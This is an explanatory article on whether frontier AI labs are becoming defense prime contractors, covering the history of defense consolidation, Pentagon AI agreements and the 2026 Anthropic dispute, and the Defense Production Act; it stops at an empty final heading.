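# Frontier AI Labs as Defense Prime Contractors

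## What a prime contractor is, and how AI labs came to work for the Pentagon

Frontier AI labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main US labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which has been part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. In 2025 these companies began selling directly to the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), and by the end of 2026 most of them had agreed to put their models on its classified networks. Some observers expect the labs to end up resembling Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and the other large firms that build American weapons. How likely that is depends a lot on what those firms are and how they became that way.

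### Primes, subcontractors, integrators and vendors

The Pentagon usually buys a weapon through a contract with one company, the prime contractor or "prime", which is responsible for delivering the whole working system. The prime hires subcontractors to do parts of the work, and they have no direct contract with the government for that work.

The Navy's Sparrow III air-to-air missile shows how a prime contractor differs from a supplier. Raytheon was the prime, so it was responsible to the Navy for delivering a missile that worked. It relied on a long chain of suppliers. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (Mullins, 2025), a history of defense buying, cites a congressional investigation which found that nobody could build the missile without 16 foreign-made parts, including transistors and memory chips. The makers of those parts were indispensable, but they were not primes, because Raytheon still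 answered to the Navy if a chip failed. An AI lab could likewise supply an essential model for a military system without being the prime.

An integrator is the firm that joins the parts into something a soldier can use. For a missile, the prime contractor usually does this itself. For military software, the integrator is often a company such as Palantir, which sells data-analysis platforms, or Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. These companies combine AI models, data and hardware from several suppliers, and may be either the prime contractor or a subcontractor.

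A commercial vendor sells the military much the same product it sells everyone else. The White House's *Department of Defense Releases New Report on Safeguarding Our National Security* (2022) describes a supplier base whose products range from intercontinental missiles to ordinary batteries and laptops. The company that made a Raytheon engineer's laptop is a vendor, and the end of the Sparrow program would barely affect it.

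These roles belong to contracts more than to companies. One firm can be a prime on Monday's program and a subcontractor on Tuesday's.

### How the primes arose

Before the Second World War, the Army and Navy made many of their weapons in their own arsenals and shipyards. Private companies took over that work during the war, then returned to civilian goods when it ended and the government cancelled their contracts. When the Korean War began in 1950, American leaders found that they could not restart arms production quickly, and from then on the country kept a permanent arms industry. The Soviet nuclear bomb and Sputnik led that industry to build increasingly complex and expensive machines.

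Many of the early Cold War contractors were large civilian companies that also did some military work. Ford and General Motors both set up defense divisions in the 1950s. Meanwhile, the government gave up much of its own capacity. According to Mullins, private yards raised their share of naval shipbuilding and repair from 55 to 85 percent between 1953 and 1960, and in 1967 Congress reserved all new construction for them.

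The firms came to depend heavily on the Pentagon later, and partly by accident. President Reagan raised defense spending by 40 percent between 1980 and 1985, while foreign competition and recession were reducing civilian orders. The military's share of American aircraft output rose from 43 percent in 1977 to 66 percent in 1985, and by then shipyards did 93 percent of their work for the military. When the Cold War ended and the defense budget fell, the firms had little civilian work to fall back on.

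In 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin and Deputy Secretary William Perry invited the heads of the big contractors to dinner. Norman Augustine, who then ran Martin Marietta, recalls in WBUR's *The last supper* (2023) that he asked Aspin why they were there, and Aspin said he probably wouldn't like the answer. Perry showed them a graph indicating that there were too many companies for the coming budgets, and encouraged them to merge. Augustine named the evening the Last Supper.

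In July 1993, as Brookings' *Merger Mania* recounts, the Pentagon's acquisition chief decided that companies could bill the department for the costs of merging, and Lockheed Martin alone expected at least $1 billion. According to the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022), mergers reduced 51 aerospace and defense primes to five: Lockheed Martin, Raytheon (now RTX), General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. Between 1990 and 2020, the number of companies making tactical missiles fell from 13 to three, and the number making surface warships fell from eight to two. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What's Left of the Defense Industry* counts from roughly 75 aerospace companies in 1980 and also arrives at five.

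Accounts differ on how much the dinner mattered. Mullins thinks the mergers would have happened anyway, and has decent evidence. A Pentagon official had told executives in 1992 that restructuring was inevitable. One econometric study concluded that the industry would have consolidated with or without official approval, and an earlier one found that defense mergers tracked mergers in the wider economy more closely than they tracked Pentagon spending. The Department of Defense puts more weight on budgets. It cites average merger volumes of $10–11 billion a year when defense spending was falling, against $4.5 billion in the years of growth after 2001. Mullins concedes that official encouragement may have sped up the mergers and spared some of them an antitrust challenge they deserved. On balance, the dinner looks like poor evidence that a defense secretary can restructure an industry by announcement.

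### One buyer and few sellers

For many weapons, the Pentagon is close to being the only buyer, a situation economists call monopsony. Since the 1990s, it has had only a handful of sellers to choose from.

Losing a competition can therefore drive a seller out of business. Major programs are rare, and the Department of Defense notes that a losing bidder may leave the market because it cannot afford to keep its designers and factories idle until the next one. Few new companies enter to replace it. The Heritage Foundation's *Promoting Defense Industry Competition for National Security's—Not Competition's—Sake* lists the obstacles to entry: the billions of dollars needed for a facility such as a submarine yard, very high compliance costs, and the need for deep knowledge of the contracting bureaucracy.

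The Pentagon also depends on its primes. It needs an uninterrupted flow of weapons, so it has to keep its suppliers in business. Once a single prime controls a program, it gets the follow-on orders without competition, and a commentary in War on the Rocks argues that the company can then largely dictate price and schedule. The Pentagon's own figures are consistent with the point about competition. Competitive contracts account for 50 to 60 percent of its contract dollars overall, but only 15 to 40 percent in major weapons and electronics.

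The government can also lose the ability to do the work itself. Mullins describes Fort Eustis, an Army base in Virginia that in 1982 handed its laundry, food and maintenance services to a Northrop company. Northrop had bid $13.9 million below the estimate for government staff. The work cost $600,000 more than those staff would have, and by the time the contract ran out, the base no longer had the people to compete for the next one.

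The Pentagon may still have bargaining power over its largest contractors, despite the mergers. The five largest contractors' share of contract dollars rose from 21.7 percent in 1990 to 31.3 percent in 2000, according to NBER's *DoD Contractor Mergers Upped Use of No-Bid, Cost-Plus Deals* (2018), which summarizes Carril and Duggan's *The Impact of Industry Consolidation on Government Procurement* (2018). Carril and Duggan found that this concentration led to more awards without competition and more cost-plus contracts, which repay a company's allowable costs and add a fee. They found no evidence that it significantly raised the cost of large weapon systems. Their explanation is that the Pentagon, as the only buyer, can hold prices down even when it has only a few big suppliers. They inferred this from the lack of evidence for a significant cost increase, but it is plausible, and it suggests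 that each side has trouble leaving the other.

### Five marks of a prime

Five features drawn from this history distinguish the primes from ordinary companies that sell to the military. No statute lists them, and a company can have most of them to varying degrees.

1. A prime takes responsibility for a whole system. A lab would show this mark if it answered to the Pentagon for, say, a complete mission-planning system, as Raytheon did for the Sparrow. Supplying the model inside another firm's system would not count.
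2. It depends on government revenue. How much varies: Dubach, in *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*, puts defense at 35.8 percent of Boeing's revenue in 2024, and nobody doubts that Boeing is a prime.
3. It makes products for one customer. The F-35 fighter, which by Dubach's figures brings in 26 percent of Lockheed's sales, has no civilian market, and foreign air forces can buy it only with Washington's consent.
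4. It lives under security rules. These govern who may work on a project, who may own the company and what its engineers may publish. Mullins counts the deliberate restriction of information among the basic distortions of the defense market.
5. It is politically entangled. When Dick Cheney, as defense secretary, tried to cancel entire programs after the Cold War, Congress blocked him, and the Clinton administration later revived some that its predecessor had tried to end.

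A company can have some of these without the others. A lab might build a special model for the military and still earn nearly all its money from civilian customers.

### From Project Maven to the classified agreements

Soon after the dinner, Perry told Aviation Week, in *Forging Industry's New Shape*, that the defense industry should depend on the commercial sector for electronics, semiconductors and software. Silicon Valley mostly moved away from military work instead. The region had grown up on military contracts, but its newer companies were making too much money from consumers and businesses to seek Pentagon work, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists recounts in *The rise of the military-technology complex*. The AI labs returned to military work as follows.

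- June 2018: After protests by thousands of employees, Google said it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to analyze drone video with AI, and it published principles that ruled out work on weapons.
- January 2024: OpenAI removed an explicit ban on military and warfare uses from its usage policy.
- November 2024: Meta opened its Llama models to defense agencies and their contractors, and around the same time Anthropic joined up with Palantir and OpenAI with Anduril.
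- February 2025: Google deleted the pledge against weapons from its principles.
- July 2025: The Pentagon made direct awards to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, as Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025).
- December 2025: The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an unclassified portal that gave its staff access to Google's Gemini.
- January 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services permit "any lawful use".
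- February 2026: Anthropic refused to lift its last two restrictions, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, Hegseth labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI announced a classified-network deal the same day.
- May 2026: The War Department announced agreements with eight companies, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX among them, to put AI on its classified networks.
- August 2026: A federal court in California ruled the measures against Anthropic unlawful, and days later ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.
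- September 2026: An appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic under a different law, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records.
- October 2026: Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, a request still pending when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote about it on November 20.

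Anthropic conceded more to the Pentagon than a simple account of three labs giving way and one holding out would suggest. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defense and intelligence agencies had been using the company's model, Claude, since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for military users already allowed them to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, and in the talks that followed it agreed to drop most of the remaining limits. It kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. So by 2026 the labs and the Pentagon had largely stopped arguing about whether the military could be a customer and were arguing about who sets the last few conditions.

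### What it means to run a model on a classified network

The government keeps classified networks separate from the public internet and opens them only to people with security clearances. The Pentagon grades cloud systems by "Impact Level". Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified data. Level 6 covers secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems, according to *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (Breaking Defense, 2026). GenAI.mil, which had 1.3 million users by May 2026, runs on unclassified networks.

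When someone uses ChatGPT at home, the question goes to a data center that OpenAI controls, and the model answers it there. The company can log the exchange, block it or later change the model. Traffic on a classified network cannot go out to the company, so technicians load a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, onto servers inside the network. If the lab later trains a better version, someone has to load that as well.

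The District Court found it undisputed that Anthropic has no back door into Claude once the model is running in a national security system, and that the company cannot see directly how the military uses it. The government version of Claude scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the scoring cannot block anything. The company had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. A missile maker is in roughly the same position after delivery, but the situation is unfamiliar to a company that normally runs its product as an online service.

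After an agreement to deploy, there is also still work to do before a system is running. In May, some of the eight companies were still settling the details of their contracts, and the Pentagon did not say when the models would be available or how much it was paying.

Removing a model has proved feasible, at least where a replacement exists. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that about 90 percent of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Michael had been a party to the dispute and had good reason to make the switch sound easy. Even so, he was speaking little more than six months after the break, and the Navy could not have replaced Raytheon on the Sparrow missile nearly that fast.

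## The case that the labs are becoming prime contractors

The prime-contractor forecast is the view that frontier labs will come to resemble the large defense primes in their business, their secrecy and their politics. Philipp Dubach, who writes on AI and economics, gives the fullest version. By Dubach's reckoning Lockheed took about 50 years to go from civil aircraft to near-total reliance on government, and he expects AI labs to get there faster. Other writers hold parts of the view, sometimes without the conclusion. Put together, the argument has four premises:

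1. Training frontier models costs more than the labs earn, which pushes them toward a patient customer with a large budget.
2. A government that expects AI to decide wars will bind its AI suppliers closely.
3. Custom models, cleared staff and classified work make the tie expensive to undo.
4. A company tied in this way takes on its customer's priorities and lobbies alongside it.

If all four hold, the founders' intentions don't matter much. Dubach thinks companies become dependent on the Pentagon by responding to incentives that compound, without ever planning to.

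### Why a lab would want the Pentagon's money

After Anthropic's break with the Pentagon in February 2026, Dubach estimated that Anthropic was burning $3–5 billion a year and that OpenAI had burned about $8 billion in 2025. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's budget request for AI and autonomous systems rose from $1.8 billion to $13.4 billion in a year. He sees steadiness as the main attraction of government contracts, which run for years, have political protection, and don't disappear when a competitor releases a better model.

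Critics on the left make a similar argument. Phenomenal World's *Defense Dividends* (2026) describes military contracts, subsidies and diplomatic support as a hedge for AI companies against poor profits at home. Jacobin's *How Big Tech Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bombs* (2026) calls the prospect of Pentagon funding too tempting to refuse. Both draw on a line of thought that Srnicek (2025) develops in the book *Silicon Empires*. According to Cerkez's summary in *AI interregnum* (2026), investors have poured money into AI on promises, with little profit so far, while competition keeps pushing down the price of using a model.

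The labs probably want the money, but it is much less clear that they need it. The $13.4 billion also has to pay for autonomous systems such as drones, so most of it was never going to AI labs. Four labs received awards worth up to $200 million each in July 2025, and a full award would have covered about nine days of OpenAI's spending beyond its income that year. The labs also have other backers. In The Blockchain Socialist's interview *AI, Empire, and the Left's Missing Voice w/ Nick Srnicek*, Srnicek says that AI has outgrown venture capital and now draws on private capital markets, sovereign wealth funds and the revenues of the big technology companies. Google can pay for training out of search advertising, so the argument that labs need defense money fits OpenAI and Anthropic much better than Google.

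The Pentagon has also been a less patient customer than this premise requires. *The Jet Makers*, a history of the aerospace industry from 1945 to 1972, describes sales collapsing almost overnight when the government cancelled an aircraft. The government paid for work in progress, but the company still had to pay for its design team and other overheads afterwards. A wave of cancellations in the summer of 1957 frightened the whole industry into looking for other business. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Lockheed Since the 1950s*, Lockheed won a contract for 115 C-5 transports in 1965, the project's cost rose from $2 billion to $5 billion, and Congress cut the order to 81 in 1969.

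### Why the government would hold its suppliers close

The second premise is the best supported of the four. Defense Secretary Hegseth wants an "AI-first" military, and Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, argued in a 22-point manifesto that America's adversaries will not stop to debate whether to build military AI. Officials who accept that argument have reason to treat an AI model differently from a laptop or a battery. Phenomenal World reads the Pentagon's AI strategy as an effort to involve private technology companies more deeply in planning and delivering defense. Dubach cites the punishment of Anthropic as proof that the government will use blunt regulatory tools on a company that doesn't cooperate.

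The companies need the government as well. A Public Seminar (2026) review of Srnicek's book lists what the data-center boom requires of a friendly state: secure supply chains for minerals, tax breaks, lighter regulation, and the power to override local opposition. Srnicek also finds that startups such as OpenAI now rely on a nationalist vision of technology for their future profits, and so favor restricting foreign access to American computing hardware. Chipmakers and cloud companies favor more open trade because they want to sell abroad.

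But a government can bind a company without buying much from it, as Srnicek's Chinese example shows. From late 2020 Beijing fined its technology giants, refused their mergers and blocked the $34 billion stock-market listing of the financial company Ant Group. This brought the companies into line with state goals without the state becoming their main customer. Srnicek accepts most of the first two premises but doesn't reach the forecast's conclusion. Public Seminar concludes from the book that the American compact between technology companies and the state is fragile.

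### Why leaving would be expensive

Dubach bases the argument for lock-in on how the Pentagon buys. More than half of its contract dollars go through agreements that typically run five years with options to extend. Palantir's contract for the Maven Smart System, the battlefield software that grew out of Project Maven, started at $480 million and has grown to nearly $1.3 billion. The system is now a "program of record", which according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists entitles it to continuing long-term funding. Security clearances take 243 days on average, so a lab that is serious about classified work has to build a parallel organization with its own hiring, buildings and security rules. Dubach thinks the first lab to build one will have an advantage that its competitors can't quickly match.

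Most of this concerns how hard it is for the Pentagon to change suppliers or for a rival lab to get in. But the forecast holds only if the lab can't afford to leave. A lab with mostly civilian customers that closed its classified division would lose the contracts and write off what it had spent there, but it would survive. And because the Maven contract belongs to Palantir, lock-in there may protect Palantir while leaving the lab that supplies the model replaceable.

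Models have been fairly easy to replace so far. Srnicek observes that when a company releases a better frontier model, "everybody just leaps over to it". He was talking about the open market, and security approvals slow switching on classified networks. Even there, the Pentagon says most of the work had moved off Claude within months of the break.

Better evidence for this premise comes from the 1940s. When military orders dried up after the Second World War, the aircraft makers tried to sell to the public. Grumman made aluminum canoes, and Convair made kitchen ranges and freezers. North American picked a product from the Sears and Montgomery Ward catalogs, then found that making it would cost 30 percent more than the shops charged. The industry had given up most of these ventures by 1948. *The Jet Makers* attributes the failures to companies being used to selling only to governments and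 airlines, and lacking the production methods and sales skills for anything else. An AI lab could end up in the same position if it let its commercial business wither. At the moment the labs have the opposite background, since they learned to sell to the public before they learned to sell to the Pentagon.

### Whose priorities change

Dubach worries that defense money will narrow research. He concedes that it doesn't crowd out private research. A 2025 study by Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen found that a 10 percent increase in government-funded defense research raised privately funded research in the same industry by 5–6 percent. But he argues that the total can grow while the range of subjects shrinks. He says Lockheed now probably does almost nothing but classified work on things like hypersonic weapons, and that little of it reaches civilian products soon enough to be useful. His argument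 is reasonable, but he is guessing about Lockheed's research.

People also carry priorities from one organization to another. OpenAI has put Paul Nakasone, a retired general who ran the National Security Agency, on its board, and its head of information security spent a decade at Palantir. Spending on defense lobbying by nine AI companies that have Pentagon awards, or large stakes in firms that do, rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade, according to the Bulletin.

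The technology industry has also influenced the Pentagon. Elke Schwarz, who studies military AI at Queen Mary University of London, told the Bulletin that Silicon Valley has reshaped the Pentagon around speed, risk and scale, to the benefit of its investors. Hegseth has abolished the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, which set detailed requirements before the military could build or buy anything. He has also made the fast, lightly regulated agreements that technology companies prefer the normal way to buy software. The labs' gradual adoption of their customer's outlook is therefore at best half of what is happening, and rewriting the customer's rules also entangles them in politics.

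### Supporters and critics

The people who most want technology companies in defense mostly dislike the primes. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, argues that the mergers after 1993 cut commercial innovation off from defense and left the country unprepared for China. He wants faster buying, less regulation and more competition. According to London Review of Books' *Collective Property, Private Control*, two early leaders of the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office also complain repeatedly in their book, *Unit X*, that huge, slow companies hold back the military's technology. One of them, Raj Shah, flew bombing missions over Iraq in 2006 in a jet that lacked cheap, widely available GPS mapping software.

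Christian Brose makes perhaps the most serious case for the change. He was staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee and is now chief strategy officer at Anduril, so he knows the buyer well and has a stake in the outcome. He describes service members managing a dozen chat windows and copying information between machines by hand, which is slow and causes mistakes. He thinks past reforms produced better versions of the same ships and aircraft but didn't address this problem. If he is right, keeping the AI companies at a distance leads to soldiers' deaths as well as inefficiency. His argument supports buying commercial AI for the military, but it gives no reason to want a lab that depends on a single customer. Sankar's complaint about the primes is a reason to avoid that dependence.

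Roberto González, a professor at San José State University, compares the defense-technology boom to the California Gold Rush, except that the prospectors are spending taxpayers' money. He expects many of the startups to fail but total funding to keep growing, as long as taxpayers can be persuaded to keep raising the Pentagon's budget. Schwarz objects to the culture itself, and says a conscientious military should not have "move fast and break things" as its motto. Srnicek mainly fears that power and profit will be concentrated in a few companies. Dubach, who doesn't quite belong with either group, thinks the ethical dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon will come to seem less important than the economics.

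### How Lockheed became dependent

Dubach's 50 years overstate how long it takes a company to come to depend on the government. According to *The Jet Makers*, government business averaged a little over 80 percent of Lockheed's sales between 1948 and 1955, within a decade of the war's end. Lockheed took much longer to give up on other business. It bought a shipbuilder, moved into electronics, and in the late 1960s bet heavily on a civil airliner, the L-1011 TriStar.

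In 1971 Rolls-Royce, which made the engines for Lockheed's TriStar airliner, went into receivership. Lockheed would have gone bankrupt too if Congress had not guaranteed a $250 million loan. Dubach lists that guarantee as a step toward Lockheed's dependence, but its purpose was to keep the company in the civilian market. The first TriStars reached an airline in 1972, and then an oil shock and a recession weakened demand, as Aviation Week's *Why Lockheed Exited The Passenger Aircraft Market* recounts. Lockheed built 250 TriStars and lost about $2.5 billion. Production ended in 1983, and the company never made another airliner. The merger that created Lockheed Martin came 12 years later.

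Boeing started out more dependent on government sales and moved in the opposite direction. The government bought all of its output in the early 1950s but only about 20 percent in the early 1970s, because its jetliners had succeeded and it had failed to win new military aircraft contracts after the Air Force stopped buying big bombers in 1962. Too little government work could evidently be dangerous as well. Douglas went from 82 percent government business in 1954 to 22 percent in 1966, the year a cash crisis over its airliners drove it into a merger with McDonnell.

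The government share of an aircraft maker's sales could fall a long way in 20 years, and whether it rose or fell depended heavily on how well the civilian product sold. If the comparison with AI labs holds, trouble in a lab's commercial business would be the best early sign that it was becoming a contractor like Lockheed, and a much better sign than a new Pentagon contract.

### Where the argument is weakest

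The argument requires all four premises to be true at once, and at a sufficient scale. If a lab's civilian business is much larger than its military work, high exit costs and a changed outlook may affect only one division. None of the premises establishes that a lab is responsible for a whole system, which is the first mark of a prime contractor.

The argument also relies on two assumptions that are in tension. Defense revenue is supposed to be steady because the Pentagon can't easily replace a supplier once its product is embedded, yet the labs are supposed to conform because the Pentagon can replace them. Dubach says outright that it will "just find a different partner" if one refuses. Both assumptions could hold at different times, since the threat could work before a lab is embedded and lock-in could protect it afterwards. But the government cut Anthropic off even though American defense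 agencies had been using Claude since 2024. A lab that can lose its place that way has good reason both to conform and to keep its other customers.

Lockheed and the Pentagon depend on each other because mergers left both with few alternatives. Dubach's forecast assumes that the number of AI suppliers will also shrink and that the government won't prevent it, but in May 2026 the Pentagon was signing up eight companies at once. Rising training costs could still reduce the number of labs, in which case the technology giants may well be the first to take over the weaker ones. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion invested in AI in 2023, according to figures Cerkez takes from Srnicek. A lab that depends on one of them for money and computing power already has a patient customer with a large budget.

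## Two rival forecasts: commercial suppliers, or firms directed by the state

Dubach's forecast depends on the Pentagon becoming a customer that a lab can't afford to lose. Two rival forecasts don't depend on this. According to the commercial-supplier forecast, the labs will remain ordinary companies with the military as one customer among many. According to the state-direction forecast, the government will get what it wants from the labs mainly through orders, penalties and licenses, however little it buys from them.

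### The military as a minor customer

The commercial-supplier forecast is that the military will get roughly the same model as civilian customers, perhaps with tighter security and different terms of use. Training a model is hugely expensive, but serving another customer costs little by comparison, so a lab wants to sell the same model to as many people as possible. A programmer, a law firm and an intelligence analyst can all use it. If the military brings in only a small part of the lab's sales, it can't expect the lab to design the product around its needs. It could pay for a separate model, but that model would soon fall behind the commercial one.

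AI companies are still a small part of the Pentagon's budget, too. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counted $5.8 billion earmarked in the last fiscal year for the nine AI companies whose lobbying it tracked. That is well under 1 percent of a budget of nearly $1 trillion.

Nobody seems to have argued for this forecast as fully as Dubach has argued for his. The people who come closest mostly say what should happen, not what will. In 1993, for example, William Perry called for the defense industry to rely on commercial electronics. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes government ownership of AI companies and softer arrangements such as equity stakes, but its case for leaving the labs to the market gives little reason to think Washington will do so. Earlier technologies that the military needed and civilians bought provide better evidence.

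### Integrated circuits

An integrated circuit, or chip, combines many electronic components in one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first working one in 1958, but private buyers doubted it was worth having. IBM, then the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company, left integrated circuits out of its new 360 series of computers. The first large orders came after NASA chose the chips for the Apollo guidance computer in 1962 and the Air Force chose them soon afterwards for the Minuteman II missile.

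Slomovic (1988), in *Anteing Up*, a RAND paper on the government's role in microelectronics, gives the federal share of the market year by year, from figures that Tilton published in 1971:

| Year | Federal share | Sold to the federal government ($ million) | All integrated circuits sold ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 100% | 4 | 4 |
| 1963 | 94% | 15 | 16 |
| 1964 | 85% | 35 | 41 |
| 1965 | 72% | 57 | 79 |
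| 1966 | 53% | 78 | 148 |
| 1967 | 43% | 98 | 228 |
| 1968 | 37% | 115 | 312 |

The federal figures include NASA and some other civilian agencies, so the military's own share was lower, and Tilton estimated the figures for the first three years. Even so, federal purchases grew almost thirtyfold while the federal share fell by nearly two-thirds, because civilian sales grew much faster. The government's share of all semiconductors, including older devices such as single transistors, fell more slowly, from 48 percent in 1960 to 6 percent in 1973, then rose to 12 percent by 1977.

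Early military demand shaped the semiconductor industry. The armed services wanted devices that worked across a wide range of temperatures, which favored silicon over germanium, the usual material at the time. In the mid-to-late 1950s they paid about twice what private customers paid for semiconductor devices. These high prices gave companies a reason to enter the business, and filling large orders taught them how to lower costs. The government also wanted a second company able to make each part, which spread know-how through the industry.

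It had much less influence on what people invented. The Army, Navy and Air Force each paid for their own programs to shrink electronics, and none of them produced the integrated circuit. The Army spent $26 million on one of these, the Micromodule Program. Kilby worked without government money, although Slomovic thinks Texas Instruments had only military customers in mind. A 1977 MIT study found that essentially none of the major semiconductor innovations came directly from defense-sponsored projects.

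Once civilian sales dominated the chip market, the Pentagon had trouble getting chips that could survive radiation and would stay in production for the whole life of a weapon. Its orders were also hard to predict. Commercial chipmakers lost interest, and the military found it harder to stay at the leading edge. In 1979 it started a program to develop very fast military chips, and the cost grew from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion. Intel refused to take part. The contractors built working chips, but by 1988 only one aircraft, the F-111D, was being fitted with them, because program managers didn't want to risk an untried and expensive part.

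This history supports the commercial-supplier forecast on revenue, but only partly on the product. The military kept trying to buy something different from what the civilian market made, and did so slowly and at high cost. A government version of an AI model could also be slow and expensive to buy.

Chipmakers relied on the government to get started and later outgrew it, whereas the labs had a mass market before they had a classified contract. This makes the commercial-supplier forecast more plausible for the labs, because state direction would require the Pentagon to reverse the trend that the chipmakers followed. The Pentagon has also had less chance to influence the technology's basic design.

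Silicon Valley also stayed in the arms industry as its chip business grew. Heinrich (2002) points out that Santa Clara County produced all of the Navy's intercontinental ballistic missiles and most of its reconnaissance satellites during the Cold War. Commercially minded companies supplied chips for weapons that other companies built. If AI follows the same pattern, the labs will supply models and other companies will be the prime contractors.

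### Cloud computing

Cloud computing, in which customers rent time on a provider's servers, is a more recent precedent. It is also closer in some respects, because cloud companies sell a continuing service and Amazon, Google and Microsoft are heavily involved in both cloud computing and frontier AI. According to Bego's Chatham House paper *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026), the cloud companies built their business on civilian customers, but their services now underpin military AI systems. Militaries are also starting to use commercial language models for intelligence analysis, command and control, and targeting.

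But Bego doesn't conclude that the relationship will stay at arm's length. The paper describes technology companies and militaries becoming dependent on each other, and suggests that strategic worries could push governments to support the AI market if investors lose patience. That would weaken the commercial-supplier forecast, which assumes that civilian demand will keep the labs independent.

### Steering a lab without buying much from it

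Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947 for telephone exchanges, and its parent company was a big enough customer to justify the research. The government was not yet a customer, but it could have taken away the civilian market by classifying the device and keeping it for military use. Bell Labs worried about this and, according to Slomovic, therefore told the military about the transistor only a week before showing it to the public.

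The state-direction forecast applies the same reasoning to AI. Hammond, a commentator quoted in *What AI nationalization could really look like*, lists procurement rules, military contracts, export controls, security designations and White House pressure as ways to shape an AI company without owning it. This approach is easier and cheaper than public ownership, and Hammond calls it "the much more likely pathway." Srnicek's account of how Beijing disciplined its technology giants also supports this forecast, although he doesn't predict that Washington will copy Beijing.

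A company excluded from government work can lose far more than its government contracts. When Hegseth announced in February 2026 that he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, he added that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* noted that this ban went well beyond what the label required. Taken literally, the ban would have stopped Nvidia, which does business with the military, from selling Anthropic the chips it needs to survive. The $60 billion in the headline is what investors had put into Anthropic, half of it in the previous month.

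The government can use export licensing to restrict a lab's civilian products directly. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Anthropic took its two newest models offline in June 2026 after the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them. By then the Pentagon was well on the way to dropping Anthropic as a supplier, and said it had already moved at least two-thirds of its AI work elsewhere. This is strong evidence for the state-direction forecast, because the government's power over the company didn't come from being its customer.

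### The Defense Production Act

The government also has a law that can compel a company to sell. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, with seven sets of powers. Three years later it let four of them expire, including the power to requisition property, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Three titles survive:

- **Title I** lets the president move government orders to the front of a company's queue and require the company to accept them. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities.
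- **Title III** lets him offer loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production that national defense needs.
- **Title VII** contains general provisions, including a power to collect information from industry.

President Biden's executive order on AI used Title VII of the Defense Production Act to require developers to report on their training runs, their model weights and the results of tests in which people try to make a model misbehave. Companies were due to start reporting safety tests in early 2024 (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). President Trump has since rescinded the order.

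Hegseth's threat was much more severe. On February 24, 2026, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Officials warned that if it refused, they might invoke the act and use its software without its agreement, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). A senior defense official said the aim was to force Anthropic to adapt its model, and governments rarely use the law in such an openly hostile way, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026).

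Whether the threat was lawful depends on what the Pentagon wanted. Rozenshtein (2026) considers the possible demands in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*. Demanding the ordinary version of Claude ahead of other customers would be routine. Demanding the same model without Anthropic's contractual limits on its use is harder to judge. The government could argue that this is an existing product on new terms, and the act lets the president allocate services on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. Anthropic could answer that it sells no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad wording arguably favors the government.

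Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would be even harder to defend. A retrained model looks like a new product, and the regulations normally let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply. Courts have also become skeptical of executive claims to sweeping powers under vague statutes. The First Amendment might also protect the choice of how to train a model if that choice is a form of expression, but the question is unsettled.

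According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must also find that the material he wants is scarce and essential to defense, and that meeting the need any other way would cause appreciable hardship in the civilian market. A model isn't obviously scarce in this sense, since technicians can copy it onto another server, but the computing power to run it might be scarce.

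The government doesn't appear to have carried out the threat against Anthropic or to have issued a Title I order to any other AI lab. When the deadline passed, it cut Anthropic off instead. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that the two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as a danger to the military's supply chain and the other treated it as essential to the military.

Congress also limits the act by extending it for only short periods. It lapsed for several weeks in the fall of 2025. The law firm Haynes Boone explains that during a lapse, agencies can't award new contracts that take priority over a company's other work. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding bill that the president signed in early September, moved the next expiry from September 30 to December 11, 2026. A House committee has voted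 41–0 for a bill that would extend the act by five years but limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. That limit may restrain a president less than it appears to, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves.

### Does pressure amount to direction?

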